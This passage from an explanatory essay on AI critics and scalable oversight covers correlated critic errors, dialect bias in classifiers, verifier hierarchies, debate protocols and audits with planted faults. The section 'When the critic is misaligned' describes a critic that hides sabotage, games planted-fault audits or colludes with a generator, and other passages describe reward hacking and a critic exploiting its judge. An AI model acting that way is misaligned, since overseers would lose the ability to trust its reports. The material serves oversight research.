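If m is 0.1, both critics miss 1% of bad outputs when ρ is 0. When ρ is 0.5, they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, more than five times as many. When ρ is 1, the second critic adds nothing and 10% still get through. (For two equally accurate models, the measure k above is the same as ρ.)

A weaker second critic can be more useful than a stronger one if its misses are less correlated with the first critic's. If the first critic misses 10% of bad outputs, adding a second that independently misses 30% leaves 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% uncaught. Adding one that also misses 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 5.5%.

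Two critics' misses are likely to be correlated even if the critics have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose each critic catches every fault in the easy half of the bad outputs and misses 20% in the hard half, or 10% overall. Even if their misses in the hard half are independent, together they miss 2% of all bad outputs, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall.

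A second critic also blocks more good outputs, as any added veto does. If each critic wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, the two together block 1.99% when their false alarms are independent and about 1.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

Using a model from another company may lower ρ, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest the benefit could shrink as models improve. Different training data can also help if the labels come from different sources, because two classifiers trained on the same labels tend to learn the same labelling mistakes, whoever builds them. The best option is probably to use different kinds of evidence, for example by rerunning a coding agent's tests instead of having a second language model read its report. Anthropic's probe and text classifier complement each other because they also use different kinds of evidence.

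An operator can estimate ρ, the correlation between two critics' misses, by giving both the same planted faults. If each misses 100 out of 1,000 and 55 of those misses are shared, ρ is 0.5. Measuring how often the critics agree on ordinary traffic can't replace this test, because they also agree when they both miss a fault.

A stronger second judge sometimes catches what the first one missed. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to handle criticism sensibly when GPT-4o judged its responses. GPT-5.2 judged the same responses and found that Claude often gave in to criticism, valid or not. GPT-5.2 cost about 17 times as much, so *RAudit* used it for only part of the study.

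### Unequal errors across groups of people

A critic can be accurate overall and still do badly for one group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues studied several widely used collections of tweets labelled for hate speech. Labellers had marked tweets as toxic more often when the tweets contained features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same association and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. Labellers were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

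Weixin Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with detectors of AI-written text in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023). They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed about 61% of the essays to AI, although they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Many of these detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

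The seven detectors also shared a blind spot. If their errors had been independent, at most about 3% of the essays would have been flagged by all seven (0.61⁷). In fact, all seven flagged 18 of the 91 essays, so a teacher who acted only on unanimous verdicts would still have wrongly accused about 20% of the writers.

There is less evidence on current guard models. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that block harmful requests to image generators. It rewrote prompts in several dialects and, because a filter might react to any unusual spelling, compared the effect with that of typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount. Typing errors had little effect, but a filter called LatentGuard flagged prompts in African American English 18.75 percentage points more often than the typing errors could explain. Another filter, OMod, missed toxic prompts in the same dialect 1.96 points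 more often.

The paper concludes that the filters react to the dialects of marginalised groups rather than to unfamiliar grammar in general. As evidence, it cites gaps close to zero for Indian English, such as 1.56 points on one filter. But 1.56 isn't much smaller than the 1.96-point gap it treats as a sign of bias, so only the larger gaps are convincing.

*RedVox* (2026) tested the safety behaviour of eight speech models without separate filters. Six of them treated non-native speakers of English worse by a statistically significant margin, though for most models the difference was negligible. Only two models showed a significant difference between men and women, which favoured women in one and men in the other.

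### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

An imperfect critic generally can't have the same precision, share of misses and share of false alarms for every group when base rates differ, though it seems reasonable to require all three. Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper about scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the following invented example, a classifier checks 1,000 posts from each of two groups.

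| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 2.2% |

Recall and precision are equal, but a harmless post from group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. This follows from the earlier formula for precision. If q stands for precision, solving that formula for the false-alarm rate gives

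f = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − q)/q.

If r and q are the same for both groups but the base rate b differs, f must differ too. The exceptions are a critic that raises no false alarms (q = 1 and f = 0) and one that catches nothing.

The false-alarm rates could be made equal by lowering group A's to 2.2%, but if precision stayed at 80%, the classifier would catch only about 36% of the harmful posts in that group. If the rate were instead 5% for both groups and recall stayed at 80%, precision in group B would fall to 64%.

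An operator has to decide which error matters most. If a flag leads to an accusation of cheating, equal false-alarm rates protect honest people in both groups equally. Equal recall matters more if harmful posts target the writers' own group, because its members suffer when those posts are missed. Equal precision lets a moderator give the same weight to a flag on either group's posts.

The base rates may be wrong. If labellers mistake a dialect for hostility, as they did in the tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, the group that uses it will appear to write more harmful posts than it does. A classifier could then be equally precise for every group when judged by those labels and still flag far too many harmless posts from that group. Telling labellers about dialect may reduce this, but somebody has to pay for new labels and check that they are more accurate.

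Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which can equalise the false-alarm rates or the recall. The operator then needs to know each writer's group, and guessing it from the text introduces new errors. Separate thresholds also don't make the classifier better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones within a group. If the classifier is worse at this for one dialect than for another, equalising the false-alarm rates will cause it to miss a larger share of the harmful posts in that dialect.

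## Checking the critic

If nobody can trust a generator's output until a critic has checked it, the critic's verdict needs checking too. A second critic could check the first, but it would then need checking itself. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this regress in terms of flaws. An answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, a report of that flaw may itself be flawed, and so may an objection to the report.

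The regress of checking each critic with another ends at a claim somebody can check directly. Answer keys and formal proof checkers end it almost immediately, but many proofs, plans and large programs have neither. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make each check easier than the one before, or to measure how often the critic is wrong.

### A verifier for the verifier

DeepSeek's model DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which formal proof checkers can't read. Shao, Luo and colleagues trained it with two layers of checking (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025).

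They began with a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs of contest problems, and the verifier earned a reward of

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

This formula doesn't depend on the list of faults. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because line 4 divides by zero. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an invented fault in line 9 still gets the full reward.

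The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a report that invents a fault in line 9 should earn little or nothing.

On proofs held out from training, the second check improved the verifier's explanations but did not change the accuracy of its scores. The average grade of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The 0.96 may be too high, because the grades came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied the reward. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed how far such a score can drift from true quality.

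Both models also shape the generator's training. The generator writes a proof, followed by its own list of faults and its own score. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is high if the generator's score for its proof is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts the generator's list of faults. A worthless proof that the generator scores as perfect earns 0, the same proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 0.24, and a correct proof that the generator scores as correct earns 1. Without this training, the generator tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

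As the generator improved, the team needed labels for harder proofs. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on every report of a fault. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score were upheld, the proof got that score. If no report was upheld, it got 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

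The team could stop at two layers because it is easier to confirm a stated fault than to find one. But the meta-verifier only judges what the verifier has reported, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch faults the verifier missed. To reduce misses, the team repeats the analysis. If each analysis has a 10% chance of noticing a fault, 64 independent analyses all miss it only about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). Repetition doesn't help if the verifier never recognises that kind of fault.

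The best evidence for the method comes from human experts' grades of the final proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. All the proofs of fully solved problems had passed 64 analyses. But a few contests are too small a sample to show how often a faulty proof would pass.

### Two debaters and a judge

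Irving and colleagues propose a game in which two models each answer the same question. The models then take turns making short statements, and a judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model can gain by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers would use the verdicts to train both models.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate where somebody should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs only enough knowledge to assess the last point, not a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. The debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and if both sides choose their best moves, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

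Counting primes shows how much a simple judge could achieve this way. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to state how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

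Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an extremely long time. In technical terms, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE with a debate, but only questions in NP without one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate, because the number of steps to check grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question.

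Real debaters are not perfect, so the practical value of debate depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder, and they say that only experiments can show where this holds.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A false argument is especially hard to refute when the critic can tell that it contains a mistake but can't find it. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice insists that the number is prime, claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. Bob knows from the test that one of these claims is false, but he might have to factor the number to say which, and that could take too long. He can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound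 argument.

Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. The debaters can't always avoid them by writing out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that a person could judge may be far too long for an AI to produce. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem also appeared in earlier experiments, without anybody designing it.

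Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only gives each of these a probability. Alice must then choose one and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, Bob can give both of Alice's claims 50%. Unless she knows where the factor is, she can't show which probability is wrong, and her argument fails. They prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computation than she uses.

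Some correct arguments also fail under these rules. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, all of them correct, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. The conclusion then has a probability of only 37%, and Alice may be unable to prove that 99% is too low. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. Unstable arguments lose, so the protocol errs toward false alarms rather than misses. According to a version from July 2026, the proof needed a correction because an earlier definition of stability had caused an error in the main theorem.

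### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

Experiments reported in 2024 supported debate only under some conditions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting. The debaters may have helped mainly by quoting the hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, on every task when the consultant's side was random. But a consultant assigned a random side argues for a wrong answer about half the time, which makes consultancy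 a weak competitor. When the judges could see all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

Carro and colleagues then ran new experiments in which 507 people answered questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Reading a debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%. Consultancy left individual accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Judging from the percentages, the debate and consultancy groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final results could easily be chance.

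The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model of each pair as both generator and critic and the weaker one as judge. The critic could agree with the generator's answer or object. Debate helped in three pairs, where the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the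 other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the objection without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single written critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

Debate may be more valuable in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as judge. In the ordinary set-up, the model was rewarded when the judge approved its solution. Its score kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, and was rewarded in that role when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and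 accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. The debate version also used a lower learning rate and learned more slowly, which may explain some of the delay in over-optimisation but not the higher peak.

The critic exploited the judge too. Its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They think this kind of exploitation is probably the default result of debate training. A word limit counters the judge's known bias towards length, but the judge may have other biases that researchers haven't found.

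Human judges are also vulnerable to manipulative rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average attempt may have a smaller effect. Developers who train on human verdicts would still reward some of this rhetoric.

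A less combative format may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lowered them by about 3% for two stronger ones.

### Auditing with planted faults

An operator can plant faults to measure how often the existing critic misses them, instead of adding another critic. The share the critic finds estimates its recall for faults of that kind. To measure false alarms, the operator also needs outputs known to be good.

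A perfect result proves less than it seems to. If a critic's true miss rate is 3%, it still has about a 5% chance of finding all of 100 independent planted faults (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). In general, after n trials without a miss, the highest miss rate m that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly m = 3/n.

After 100 trials without a miss, the critic's true miss rate could still be about 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. If the critic misses 10 faults out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 5% to 18%.

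These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Testing a critic on a hundred versions of the same arithmetic slip may reveal little more than testing it on one or two.

The share of planted faults that a critic finds can also help estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose a critic finds 90 of 100 planted faults in a program, along with 45 real ones. If it finds real faults at the same rate, the program had about 45/0.9 = 50 real faults, and about five remain. But if it finds only 60% of real faults, the program had about 75, and about 30 remain.

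Planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones if they are deliberately difficult, like those for CriticGPT, or easier if they follow a fixed rule that a critic learns to recognise. People also can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. An operator can add real faults found in other ways, such as bugs that users reported after a release, but these are also a biased sample because they include only faults that somebody noticed.

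### When the critic is misaligned

A critic might be able to find a fault and still not report it. A misaligned critic, for example, might let another model's sabotage through because this serves an unwanted goal it acquired in training. Good audit results may be weak evidence of how such a critic will act when the sabotage is real.

A critic's reports can still be useful if people can check them. An engineer who reads that a program sends passwords to an outside address can look at the relevant line, whatever the critic's goals are. Even occasional accurate reports help. If the critic describes a hidden backdoor in only 1% of its attempts, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one description. But the engineer has to check every claim. If a fifth of those attempts also produce a false claim that takes ten minutes to dismiss, the engineer spends ten hours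 dismissing false claims about one program.

Slips by the generator are much less helpful, because if it leaves out the backdoor in 1% of its programs, the engineer can't tell which ones.

This method fails when the critic reports nothing, because a clean report contains no claim to check. A critic that hides sabotage without making a mistake gives the same clean report for a safe program and a sabotaged one. If it can tell planted faults from real sabotage, it could also report every planted fault and ignore the sabotage, and the audit would show perfect recall. Audits are therefore more informative when planted faults are hard to distinguish from real ones.

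Debate gives each side a reason to point out the other's faults, but only if training has made both sides try to win. If the generator and the critic share a goal that outweighs winning, the critic may raise a trivial objection and leave the serious fault unmentioned. This possibility deserves particular attention when the two are copies of one model, as in the debate training by Kenton and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers prompted the model to misbehave, and training still improved its accuracy, with a larger gain when it included debate. That is encouraging, but a prompt is probably easier to override than a goal the model learned in training.

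### People who rely on the report

The regress often ends with a person who reads the critic's report and decides what to do. Some early evidence suggests that people can benefit from an imperfect assistant. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, critiques helped people find more of the deliberate flaws in summaries.

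People may be worse at rejecting a critic's mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which models argued for true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth, but true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. This is a problem because people are most likely to want a critic when they are unsure. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

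Another risk is that people stop checking the output themselves when the critic finds no problems. In her talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz said that the company was already starting to see people rely on it, and that they might treat its approval as proof that code is safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how often the reviewer's comments go unaddressed as an indirect measure of this, and she said the problem was not yet prominent. But this measure can't show how carefully people read code that received no comments.

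The harm from relying on clean reports depends on how many bugs the person would find without them. Suppose a programmer working alone finds half of the bugs, and a critic finds 70%. If the programmer keeps reading everything and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. If the programmer stops reading whenever the report is clean, and each program has at most one bug, they miss 30%, which is still better than the 50% the programmer would miss alone. But with a critic that finds only 40%, they would miss 60%, which is worse than the programmer alone.

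To test whether a critic's clean reports make programmers less careful, a team can plant bugs that the critic is known to miss and check whether programmers find fewer of them after reading a clean report than with no report.
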